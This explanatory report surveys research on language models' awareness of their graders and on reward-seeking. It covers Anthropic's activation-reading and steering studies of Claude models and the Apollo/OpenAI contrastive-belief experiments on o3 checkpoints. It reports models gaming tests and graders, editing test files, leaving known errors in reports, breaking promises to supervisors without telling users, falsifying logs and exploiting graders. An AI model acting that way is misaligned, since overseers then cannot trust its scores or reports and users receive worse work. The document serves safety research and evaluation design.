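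Both accounts could be true of the same model on different tasks, or of different sentences in one transcript. Researchers could test which one applies by cutting off the chain of thought just before the model first mentions a grader and sampling many continuations. If nearly all the continuations end in the same choice, including those that never mention a grader, the choice was already settled before that point. If the choice varies with what the model concludes about the grader, that reasoning probably helps determine the choice.

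## Awareness of graders that the model does not write down

The studies of o3 counted only what the model wrote about its graders, so they would have missed any awareness it did not write down. Anthropic has looked for this unwritten awareness in its Claude models, mainly by using the verbalizer to turn internal activations into short descriptions. A model with grader awareness internally represents that something will score its output, and sometimes how. This belief is correct during reinforcement learning, because every episode gets a score. The important questions are what else the model represents about the grader and whether it acts on those representations.

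### The first cases

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed descriptions of a grader in episodes where the model wrote nothing about one. It called this rare and published two cases. In one, the model was repairing a program that failed some of its tests, and about 10% of the tokens produced descriptions that mentioned a grader, including worries about a penalty. The prompt had said that most of the reward would come from making the tests pass, but the model's text never mentioned grading. Anthropic didn't test whether the unwritten awareness affected the model's actions.

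Sparse autoencoders, another tool, which breaks activations down into separate features, failed to confirm the finding. In the same episode, they revealed a feature associated with knowingly breaking a rule, but none for a grader. Anthropic suspected that its autoencoders were too small to have learned one. The autoencoders failed again on Claude Mythos 5, and this time Anthropic suggested that awareness of a grader may be a compound of simpler concepts, which would make it hard to isolate.

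In a few of the cases Anthropic has published, the descriptions suggest that a model was hiding something about its work from a presumed grader.

The next model with a published rate was Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, a news summary, reports that the model's activations showed awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, even though neither the prompts nor the responses mentioned grading. The figure applies to reinforcement learning, not to conversations with users, and it doesn't distinguish between merely noting that a grader exists and working out how to please it.

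### Nominal and exploitative awareness

Anthropic drew that distinction in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Awareness is nominal if the model just notes that a grader exists, and exploitative if the model explicitly considers how the grader will interpret its actions. In the bus example, "a judge will read this summary" would be nominal, and "the judge will want a figure and can't check it" would be exploitative.

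Anthropic's definition of "exploitative" awareness covers more than taking advantage of a grader's weaknesses. A model that thought "the grader will see that I tested this properly" would also be considering how the grader will interpret its actions, though it would be doing nothing wrong. Exploitative awareness is therefore closer to score prediction than nominal awareness is, but it does not measure how well the model predicts scores, because the definition does not require the model to be right about the grader.

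The researchers measured both kinds with much the same 50-token method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used for awareness of tests, but added a second check. A Claude model reviewed the flagged descriptions with the surrounding text and a summary of the task, then judged whether the episode really showed unwritten awareness and, if so, which kind.

The study covered only programming tasks. Anthropic had sorted its training environments by the risk that a model would exploit a model judge for higher reward, based on the prompts and what each environment was meant to teach. Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else. Most of the awareness was nominal, and the model almost never wrote it down.

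This pattern makes sense if the model has learned where thinking about a grader improves its score. Code either passes a test or fails, but wording may influence a judge that scores the model's behavior. Alternatively, the high-risk prompts might look more like tests to any reader, and the verbalizer might be describing that resemblance.

### A check with probes

The researchers used linear probes to check the verbalizer. They compared the neutral prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" with five variants. The mildest variant added only that this was a training episode, and the strongest added that the Assistant was using a style that exploits a model judge. Each comparison gave a direction $w$. For each activation $h$ from a training episode, they calculated

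$$\frac{(h-\bar h)\cdot w}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of all the activations they had collected. Subtracting the average removes what all the activations have in common, and dividing by the lengths leaves only how closely the two directions align.

The alignment was generally stronger in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, it was stronger in the episodes that the verbalizer method flagged. The second comparison is better evidence because it is less likely to reflect differences between the two sets of tasks.

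The two methods agreed less well when Anthropic used them to measure Mythos 5's awareness of being in a test. The correlation was positive but small, and for many test scenarios the verbalizer's results differed clearly from those for real use, but the probes' results didn't. The methods may pick up different aspects of awareness, or one or both may be noisy. Their agreement on awareness of graders makes it less likely that the whole pattern is an artifact of the verbalizer, but it doesn't validate any exact rate.

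### Growth during training

In the high-risk environments, both kinds of awareness became more common during training, and nominal awareness increased more. A separate monitor checked the chain of thought for references to guidelines or instructions that weren't in the task, on the theory that a model might invent these when it is thinking of a grader. Such references also became more common, but the monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the verbalizer method did.

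This resembles the growth of written metagaming during o3's training, but such growth isn't universal. After separating programming from other tasks and long episodes from short ones, Anthropic found that the rate at which Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote about graders stayed fairly constant during training. Long episodes contained much more writing about graders, so a change in episode length could have looked like a change in the model.

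Anthropic studied a version of Mythos 5 that differs in important ways from the released model, and it warns that the released model's results could be significantly different.

### Suppressing grader awareness

To test whether grader awareness affects the model's behavior, Anthropic suppressed it by steering. They built three directions by contrasting the neutral prompt with prompts saying that a grader would score the code, that the Assistant was exploiting its judge, or that it was using a style that explicitly exploits a judge. They subtracted each direction while the model worked on a random sample of the high-risk tasks, keeping the steering too weak to noticeably harm the text.

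They then measured three habits that the model often showed when presenting its programming work to users:

- It flagged minor decisions as judgment calls.
- It drew attention to its own good conduct, which Anthropic calls "virtue signaling".
- It declared that it had followed the user's instructions.

Steering made these habits less common. The reward for behavior in the same environments also fell, most of all with the most specific of the three directions. The researchers didn't quantify other effects, but they found that steering mainly changed how the model presented its work, rather than the work's overall content or how the model approached the programming. They saw no dramatic increase in misaligned behavior.

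The three habits look like exaggerated versions of things a developer might reasonably want. For example, users should hear about decisions that could have gone another way, but not about every variable name. A grader that rewards openness may reward both kinds of disclosure. Anthropic says that graders encourage the habits, which it calls "not even obviously desirable", so at least some of the lost reward probably reflected grader bias rather than quality.

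### What the steering shows about cause

The habits became less common in the steering experiment, so whatever the three directions represent was helping to produce them. If selection alone had produced the habits, and thoughts about a grader were a by-product with no effect on them, removing those thoughts should have left the habits in place. In a passage that Anthropic reproduces about testing Claude Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute says it is unclear whether models can act on awareness of a test without writing about it, though there is some evidence that they can. The steering experiment is evidence that a model can act on awareness of a grader without writing about it.

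The habits may still have come from selection. If the model happened to think of a grader, explained its choices at length and earned a high reward, training would have strengthened the whole sequence. In later episodes, the model could then follow a rule such as "Someone will grade this, so explain every choice," which requires awareness of a grader but no prediction of how any particular judge will score the work.

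It's also uncertain what the directions contain. The most specific one comes from a prompt that mentions a style as well as a judge. Subtracting it might directly make the writing less showy, regardless of what the model believes about graders, which could explain why it lowered the reward most. Anthropic's control direction, again about trains, can't rule this out. A better control would be a direction built from a prompt about writing code with elaborate explanations for a colleague. The direction built from a prompt that mentions only grading is less open to this objection.

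Anthropic also did not measure how much of the fall in reward came from grader bias and how much from lower quality. Blind human ratings of the code and explanations from the steered and original models could have shown whether users lost anything. Without such ratings, the result fits the idea that awareness helps a model collect the biased part of its score, but it doesn't rule out a small loss of useful communication.

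Anthropic gives two reasons to worry about grader awareness. It could stop good behavior from carrying over to real use, where the model doesn't expect a grader. It could also teach the model to satisfy the letter of a task at the expense of its purpose. The steering experiment is mainly relevant to the first concern. A direct test of the second would push the model towards grader awareness and check whether exploitation increases. Anthropic describes this test but doesn't report running it.

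### From training to real use

Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of its own staff using the model for programming. The model therefore responds to something that distinguishes its training tasks from real work. It would matter little if habits such as virtue signaling faded outside training. But suppose a developer trained a model to admit its mistakes, with a judge checking the admissions. It would be a serious problem if the model became less candid when it no longer expected a judge.

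To find out what the model was responding to, the researchers made some training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and replacing parts of the surrounding software with parts from a real product. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but the verbalizer method found at most a modest reduction in grader awareness.

Anthropic concludes that other features of the training prompts also contribute to the habits, because a small reduction in grader awareness should have had little effect on them if that awareness were the only cause. For instance, a model might have learned to explain itself at length whenever a request is worded in a certain way. However, the measurement records only whether an episode contains grader awareness, so it could miss that awareness becoming weaker within the episodes it still flags.

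### Later models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists grader awareness first among recurring themes. The descriptions often suggested that the model was considering what a grader would prefer, or justifying a choice by what the grader would or wouldn't check.

In the published example, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the verbalizer produced "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. If the verbalizer's output is accurate, the model made a rough prediction about its grader and left an error in its work. But it could also have forgotten the note, and Anthropic doesn't report suppressing the thought to see whether the note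 would return.

A model can also find a way to please a grader and choose not to use it. Anthropic reviewed 350 transcripts in which Opus 5 took tests of its hacking or AI research skills. In 16, the model found a way to get more points but decided against it, for example because it considered this gaming the test. Anthropic was looking for deliberate underperformance, so the review doesn't show how often the model took such opportunities.

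Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved well throughout a simulated conversation, covering many months, with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It declined to make the user's major decisions and kept encouraging contact with friends, family and a therapist. Anthropic found that the verbalizer repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. We can't tell from the transcript whether a real user would have received the same advice.

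The table shows why these findings don't add up to a trend.

| Model | Transcripts examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Training episodes | Two published cases, described as rare |
| Opus 4.8 | A sample of training episodes | Signs in about 5% |
| Mythos 5 (a different version) | Programming tasks in training | Common in some high-risk environments |
| Opus 5 (mostly an early checkpoint) | Transcripts that monitors had flagged as concerning | A recurring theme |
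| Mythos 5.1 (an early checkpoint) | Transcripts that monitors had flagged as concerning | A recurring theme |

Grader awareness may have increased between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, but Anthropic also searched more thoroughly the second time and focused on the tasks where awareness was most likely. For Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the transcripts came from a pool of suspicious behavior, so even a precise rate would be weak evidence of how often grader awareness occurs in ordinary training.

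The 43% figure that cheema discusses for Claude Mythos 5.2 measures awareness of a test rather than of a grader. The scale used to score it would also be useful for measuring awareness of graders, because it separates awareness linked to a concrete choice from awareness that isn't. The distinction between nominal and exploitative awareness concerns only what the model is thinking, so a model could have exploitative thoughts without acting on them.

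### How far to trust the readings

Anthropic cautions that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that the model is reasoning about it or acting on it. The wording of the descriptions can help distinguish these cases. In the emotional support conversation, the verbalizer produced phrases such as "a reward-model scoring example", which sound like labels for a type of document. A model trained on many such documents might recognize the type without expecting anyone to score its reply. "Maybe the grader is lenient" sounds much more like deliberation. But this difference is only a hint, because the wording comes from the verbalizer, which can get details wrong.

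The rates also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If a share $f$ of the tokens in an episode carries signs of a grader, and the verbalizer reads them all correctly, the chance of finding at least one in 50 random tokens is

$$1-(1-f)^{50}$$

In the Mythos Preview episode with signs in 10% of tokens, the chance of sampling at least one such token is over 99%. If only 1% of tokens had these signs, the chance would be about 39%, and sampling 300 tokens would raise it to about 95%. The smaller sample could easily miss a brief thought at the moment of a decision, even if that thought mattered more than a long stretch of nominal awareness. False alarms, by contrast, raise the measured rate. The second review by a Claude model should remove some of them, but it may also discard real cases.

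Whether awareness counts as unwritten depends on the monitor used to read the text. In the Mythos 5 study, awareness almost never appeared in the text, whereas Mythos 5.1 often wrote about its graders during training. The models and tasks differed, and only the monitor for Mythos 5.1 searched for reasoning about graders in general.

Claude models also do much of the checking, including judging the verbalizer's descriptions, investigating suspicious transcripts and sorting the findings into themes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on LessWrong, objects that agreement between evaluators from one model family may reflect shared assumptions. For instance, a Claude judge might read "evaluation" in a description as a sign of a grader when the word refers to evaluating a formula. People could estimate how often this happens by labeling a sample of the descriptions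 themselves.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, but Beigi and colleagues' suppression experiment on a Qwen model offers a partial outside comparison. In that experiment, suppression reduced reward hacking in the programs themselves, whereas Anthropic mainly saw changes in presentation.

The difference may come from the graders. Beigi and colleagues used incomplete tests, so their model could score higher by changing its code. In the environments where Anthropic tried steering, reward depended partly on a judge's opinion of the model's behavior, and the model could influence that opinion through its explanations. If the graders do explain the difference, the mild effects in Mythos 5 are only weak evidence that effects will be mild wherever a model is aware of its grader.

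## Testing whether beliefs about the grader change behavior

Steering can remove more than a model's thoughts about its grader, so researchers have also tried changing what the model believes about the grader. In the bus example, they would convince the model that the judge has the report, then check whether the model drops the invented ridership figure.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents claiming that reward models give high scores to certain behaviors for no good reason. They then reinforced some of those behaviors in further training. The model went on to show behaviors it believed reward models score highly, including some that training had never reinforced. Reward can't have selected for those, so the model was evidently using what it had read. But Marks and colleagues deliberately gave the model this hidden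 objective, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI define and measure reward-seeking by how strongly a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that scores well without representing a grader doesn't count. The definition covers models that want a grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it for another purpose, such as avoiding further training.

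To change a model's beliefs, the researchers used synthetic document finetuning. They had a language model write thousands of news articles, textbooks, memos and other documents as though a false claim were true, then trained a copy of the model under study on them. The trained copy tends to answer questions and act as though the claim were true.

Most of the claims concerned three style choices in Python code: whether to build a list with a loop or a compact expression called a list comprehension, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors or let the program stop when one occurs. The researchers chose these features because none has a correct answer, so a model has little reason apart from the claims to prefer either option.

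A model's belief about its grader is not enough to explain its behavior. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions and starts writing more of them. It might be doing this to get the reward, but Højmark and colleagues point out that it might also have inferred that users want comprehensions, or training might have made comprehensions more salient.

The researchers ran into this problem in their first experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European Union regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. Its behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents named, so the researchers couldn't tell from the size of the shift whom it was trying to please.

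They therefore taught each copy about two authorities with opposite preferences. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another learned the reverse. If the grader's preferences influence the model more than the users' do, the first copy should write more comprehensions than the second. In other pairs, they replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or EU law. EU law served as a control because it has little relevance to programming.

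According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the method, each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each authority. The documents described what the authorities wanted but never how AI models behaved, because a model might have imitated that behavior. In one invented transcript, OpenAI's leadership presents double quotation marks as a matter of company values.

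The researchers had two reasons to instill beliefs about the preferences through training rather than state the preferences in the prompt, which would have been much less work. The claims are false and often implausible, so a model might not believe them if it read them in a prompt. A capable model might also recognize an explicit conflict between authorities as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want to see. When the beliefs come from earlier training, the prompt can be an ordinary programming request.

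### Calculating the gap

Let $p_1$ be how often a feature such as list comprehensions appears in the work of the copy that believes the grader wants it and the other authority wants its opposite. Let $p_2$ be the rate for the copy that holds the reverse beliefs. The measure is the difference between the two rates after each is converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the feature appears:

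$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds are more useful than plain rates when a feature is already very common or very rare. A feature that appears 95% of the time can't become more than five percentage points more common, but its odds can still rise a great deal. (To avoid infinite values, the researchers add one imaginary case with the feature and one without it before calculating each rate.)

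In an experiment on honesty, the documents described situations in which an AI agent must either covertly break a constraint to finish its task or admit failure. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then took a test called Broken Promises Coding, in which the model needs an editing tool to finish its work but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it.

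The researchers compared an early and a late checkpoint from an o3 training run in which metagaming grew. They ran each checkpoint about 300 times.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The gaps come from these calculations:

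$$\text{Late: }\ln\frac{0.87}{0.13}-\ln\frac{0.09}{0.91}\approx1.90+2.31\approx4.2$$

$$\text{Early: }\ln\frac{0.40}{0.60}-\ln\frac{0.24}{0.76}\approx-0.405+1.153\approx0.75$$

The odds of breaking the promise were higher when the model believed the grader rewarded completion, by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one.

The late checkpoint had already broken promises about as often before it trained on any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break them. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made the model keep its promise most of the time. It made little difference whether the model believed that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, as long as the grader seemed to want the task finished.

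At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that so many documents about honesty made the model more honest in general. Comparing the two copies partly controls for this, since both were given documents about honesty, but the documents would still have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader.

The same pattern appeared in Log Falsification, where the model has a reason to falsify readings. In both tests, the beliefs made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. However, every pair of authorities in the honesty experiment included the grader, so it can't show whether the late checkpoint had become more sensitive to graders' views on honesty in particular or to any authority's. The researchers did test a pair without the grader for the three style features.

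### Models with known loyalties

To check the method, the researchers built three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each meant to please a different authority. For each version, they told the model whom to please, kept the runs in which it did so, and rewrote its reasoning to present this loyalty as its own preference. They then trained the model on the rewritten runs.

On a set of short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. For example, the grader-pleasing version used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader favored them and users opposed them than when those preferences were reversed. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions also gave the expected results on three tests that were more complicated.

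On those three tests, however, the user-pleasing version's average gap slightly favored the grader over users. Researchers who didn't know how this model was trained would have concluded that it gave the grader's preferences at least as much weight as users' preferences.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* attributes this result to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader on all four tests, so the training had to overcome that tendency, and it moved the gap toward users on every test. The paper also describes the user-pleasing version as the least thoroughly trained of the three. When asked directly whom it served, it named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their own authority 94% and 99% of the time.

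A separate test of behavior weakens the last explanation. The user-pleasing version acted for its authority in 72% of samples, compared with 70% for the leadership-pleasing version and 67% for the grader-pleasing one. With only 54 samples per version, these small differences mean little, but they give no sign that the user-pleasing version was less loyal in practice. The results support using the method to compare a model before and after training, but give less reason to trust its ranking of the authorities for a single model.

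The same behavioral test also showed that training on the documents had the side effect of weakening the loyalties the researchers wanted to measure. After this training, the three versions acted for their own authority in only 37% to 46% of samples, though each still favored that authority by about three to one over either of the others.

### The trend during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, from early to late in the run. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, which made 144 copies in all. They tested the copies on 14 programming evaluations. Ten of these set the programming task in a situation such as a falsified compliance report or an oversight monitor the model could disable, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

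During training, the gap in the grader's favor grew, on average, against each of the three other authorities. Gaps among those three changed much less. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to anything it had read about an authority's wishes.

The gap in the grader's favor grew unevenly across the evaluations. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

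| Evaluation | Against users | Against OpenAI's leadership | Against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Broken Promises Coding | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Ethical dilemmas with coding | 0.17 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the ten other evaluations, the probability was above 0.95 in 20 of 30 comparisons. The researchers don't know why the ethical dilemmas and the longer exercises show less growth. The longer exercises are closer to ordinary programming work, so their weaker growth limits what the average implies about everyday use.

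These probabilities account for the limited number of test samples but not for chance differences between trained copies. The researchers trained only one copy for each combination of beliefs. When they trained five copies of a smaller model with the same beliefs, the rate of comprehensions varied by 4 to 6 percentage points, which is less than most of the gaps they report. But the five copies read mostly the same documents, and fully independent copies would probably have varied more. Each average in the table's last row combines many copies and tests, so this variation is unlikely to explain the overall trend, though it could affect individual entries.

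All four checkpoints also come from a single training run. Another developer's training, or even another run at OpenAI, might produce a different trend.

### Models trained to hack their tests

Two models trained by Redwood Research provided an independent check. Redwood had rewarded versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which come from different developers, for passing programming tests, and both learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. A model could do this out of a narrow habit, and Højmark and colleagues give the example of one that always adds a command to skip difficult tests without ever reasoning about reward. If a model has only that habit, reading that graders like single quotation marks should not lead it to start using them.

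The hacking models responded more to beliefs about the grader. On the short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor for list comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version, and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The larger increase for gpt-oss fits the Redwood staff's earlier impression that it had absorbed the training more deeply.

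The documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned, so the results suggest that training on one kind of hack can make models more responsive to graders' preferences in general. The hacking models also generally showed larger gaps than the original models on the other three tests. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on Broken Promises Coding, where the gaps were small or negative and very uncertain. Kimi almost never wrote error-handling code on that test, whichever documents it had read, and its reasoning rarely mentioned them.

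Training on the documents changed the hacking models too. Afterwards, the gpt-oss version edited test files in only 2% of cases, no more often than the original model did after the same training. It still passed a deliberately impossible test more often than the original (39% against 16%), usually by writing a program that gave the contradictory answer only in that case. The measurement therefore comes from a model that still hacked, but behaved somewhat differently from the one Redwood had trained.

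### A different answer from the prompt

The researchers also tried the simpler method of stating the authorities' preferences in the prompt. This method reliably identified which authority a model had been told to put above everything else. Using it, they found that both the early and the late o3 checkpoints favored the grader, but they found no consistent increase in this preference during training.

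The result depended on where the conflict appeared in the prompt. When it was in the system or developer instructions, which rank above the user's message, the early checkpoint favored the grader more than the late one did. When it was in the user's message, the gap against users rose from 56 to 69 percentage points, while the gap against OpenAI's leadership barely changed, from 50 to 48. The five other tests described earlier also gave mixed results on which checkpoint favored the grader more.

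The researchers think the late o3 checkpoint reasoned so much about the test's purpose that its final choice no longer reflected its attitude to the grader. This checkpoint was also worse than the early one at following instructions in general, which would shrink its response to anything in a prompt. The prompt method can also be fragile, as GPT-5.5's results show. When the conflict was in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favored the grader over users by 40 points and over the leadership by 19. After one added line made the task look like a hidden test, it favored users over the grader by 5 points and the leadership over the grader by 9.

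These are good reasons to distrust the prompt method. The researchers also reject its ranking because they expected reward-seeking to grow during training, and the document method showed that it did. That argument is partly circular, because whether reward-seeking grew is what the methods are meant to measure. The hacking models could provide a better test, since there is independent reason to think they became more reward-seeking. If the prompt method failed to detect that change, the case for preferring the document method would be stronger.

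### Did the model remember both sides?

A model can learn a fact from documents and still fail to recall it when it matters. When the researchers asked, all four o3 checkpoints correctly described the grader's preferences, and usually the other authority's too. But while programming, they often mentioned neither. In the four original evaluations, when their reasoning did mention a preference, it was almost always the grader's, rather than that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or the requirements of EU law.

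This weakens the claim that the model chose the grader over its developers. A model that remembers only that graders like single quotation marks may not notice any conflict. It might assume that users like them too, which is the explanation the second authority was supposed to rule out. In one transcript the researchers picked as an example, the late checkpoint recalls the grader's preference for single quotation marks and uses them, without mentioning that the leadership wants double ones.

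The honesty experiment provides at least one clearer case. In another selected transcript, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentions that OpenAI's leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure, then turns to how the grader would mark its work. The checkpoint then makes a promise and breaks it without telling the user.

A model's recall of preferences may depend on whom it tries to please. After training on documents about both authorities, the leadership-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b correctly stated EU law's preference only 27% of the time. When trained on the EU documents alone, it was right every time, so it could learn the fact, but the leadership's competing preference interfered. In some answers, it recalled both preferences and then gave the leadership's, reasoning that this was what the leadership would want. If the o3 checkpoints failed to recall users' wishes for a similar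 reason, their poor recall would be a symptom of reward-seeking rather than an error in measuring it.

A less worrying explanation is that the model may also think of graders more readily as it becomes a better programmer. Graders have more to do with code than company leaders or regulators do. The researchers suggest testing this explanation by comparing the grader with PEP 8, the official style guide for Python, but haven't yet done so. They note that the trend also appears in evaluations built around ethical conflicts, where the link with routine programming is weaker. However, those evaluations still ask the model to write code.

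### Other explanations the researchers tested

The late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often than the early one. Among the responses with the longest reasoning on the ten added evaluations, the share that mentioned the documents rose from about 1% to 11%. The growing gap might therefore reflect better recall rather than a change in priorities.

To test this, the researchers kept only the responses that correctly recalled at least one authority's preference and got none wrong. The average gap in the grader's favor still grew against each of the other authorities, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each comparison. But this left very little data. On each of the ten added evaluations, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses qualified, and several evaluations dropped out. A response also qualified if it recalled only the grader's preference, so the check doesn't show what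 the model does when it recalls both preferences.

The late checkpoint still had the larger gap when the researchers compared responses with similar amounts of reasoning. The trend also stayed the same when they included garbled responses and when they measured the gap in percentage points, so the logarithms didn't create it.

The researchers also tested whether the late checkpoint found the documents about graders more believable than the others, by asking both checkpoints to rate the realism of sample documents from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's ratings were slightly lower for every authority, by about 0.2 to 0.9 points, and graders did not appear to be an exception. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* treats this as weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document it is shown may not reflect how much it believed similar documents in training.

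The researchers had other models scan about 80,000 responses for signs that a model thought its new beliefs were planted, then read the most suspicious ones. They found one case, in which a hacking model wrote that the information about grading might be "a red herring". The scan couldn't detect doubts that a model didn't write down.

### How deep the implanted beliefs go

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether the beliefs a model learns from synthetic documents affect it as deeply as its answers suggest. Earlier work had found that models that learn to hack their tests can start to misbehave in other ways, apparently because they associate hacking with bad conduct. Jose and Stastny tried to break that association by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as acceptable and useful to developers.

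The documents seemed to work, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates, and judged its own hacks more favorably. But when Jose and Stastny trained it on programming tasks with exploitable tests, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without reading the documents. On a combined scale where higher is worse, its four training runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents.

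Synthetic documents had the intended effect when they created a new association. One model read that models which hack tend to judge moral questions by consequences, and after it learned to hack, it judged them that way much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add an association but may fail to override an old one, even when the model's answers suggest that the override worked.

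Their experiment doesn't refute the o3 results, because it measured the effects of later training, whereas the o3 experiments measured behavior right after the model had read the documents. But it does suggest that the o3 results on style are more trustworthy than the others. A model probably has few firm beliefs about which quotation marks graders like, so the documents on style mostly added something new.

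One set of honesty documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership would rather have the model finish a task dishonestly than admit failure. The late checkpoint may not have accepted this claim, because it conflicted with what the model already believed. If so, the copy that broke its promise only 9% of the time may have believed that both the grader and the leadership wanted honesty, and its good behavior would not show that it put the grader first. The 87% rate is harder to explain this way, because the documents behind it made the more plausible claim that the leadership wanted honesty.

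That rate could also come from a strong habit of finishing tasks, which might lead the model to ignore what it had read about the leadership and break its promise for no reward. To check this, researchers could test a third copy with documents in which both the grader and the leadership want honesty. If its rate were also about 9%, that would mean the leadership's wishes made little difference once the grader wanted honesty. A fourth copy, with documents that describe only the leadership's wishes, could show whether those wishes affect the model when it has read nothing about the grader.

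### Models with safety training

None of the o3 checkpoints had been through safety training, which is meant to make a model honest and teaches it whose instructions come first. The released o3 might respond quite differently to the same documents, so the 87% figure is not an estimate of how often any public model would break a promise. In the simpler test with odd and even numbers, the released o3 followed the grader less often than the late checkpoint did.

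But safety training doesn't necessarily remove the tendency to favor the grader. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b safety training before releasing it, and the unmodified model still showed the tendency. Applying the method to o3 before and after its safety training would show how much the training changed this behavior. If the gap shrank on the honesty tests but not on the style features, the training might have taught the model to be honest in familiar situations without reducing its overall tendency to favor the grader.

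The method may also become less reliable as models improve. The researchers warn that a more capable model might notice that its beliefs had been altered and hide how it would otherwise act. They also had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked well, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents haven't changed its beliefs.

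## What oversight can still measure

A score can accurately record a grader's opinion and still mislead the people who rely on it. Developers use scores to train a model, decide whether to release it, and monitor it after release, and they draw a different conclusion from the score for each purpose. If a model can predict its graders, or recognize when one is present, only some of these conclusions remain reliable.

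### What makes a score valid

In a 2025 account of models cheating on tests, NIST, the US standards agency, wrote that a test measures what it is supposed to only if its tasks and scoring capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming by the model. NIST therefore counts a solution as cheating if it violates that intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or knew the solution was unwanted. By this standard, the bus summary's 8 out of 10 is a faulty measurement of accuracy even if the model believed the ridership figure.

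In one example from NIST, Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught some of them looking up benchmark answers online. When the company blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%. A model that looks up an answer may not have broken any rule, but its score no longer shows what it can work out for itself. Such loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because a model that does the task as intended may score lower than one that doesn't.

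NIST also asks whether a result will hold outside the test, a property researchers call external validity. A test of honesty might record a model's behavior perfectly and still lack external validity if the model is honest only when it recognizes that it is being tested.

### Scores as a training signal

A rising reward during training doesn't always mean that the model is getting better at its task. Selection alone can raise the reward without that improvement, as Liu and colleagues' experiments with model judges showed. Changing the judge can expose a habit fitted to the old one, because the model's scores may drop. But a model that can predict what the new judge will accept could keep its scores high, and developers would lose that warning.

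A rising reward still shows that the model is producing more of what the grader accepts. To learn whether users also want this, developers need a better measurement of at least a sample of the outputs. In Beigi and colleagues' main experiment, for example, only the complete tests showed that the model had begun to solve fewer problems.

### Tests of finished models

Tests of ability remain more reliable than tests of conduct when a model can predict how it will be graded. A model may predict that its grader will reward a correct proof, but this doesn't help it find one. If the problem is hard, the answer isn't available to the model and the checking is sound, a correct answer is good evidence of ability, whatever the model predicts about the grading.

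Checking can fail even in mathematics. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a run in which Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the exploit spread to others within 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. A "solved" conjecture from such a run means little until someone has repaired the grader and checked the solution again.

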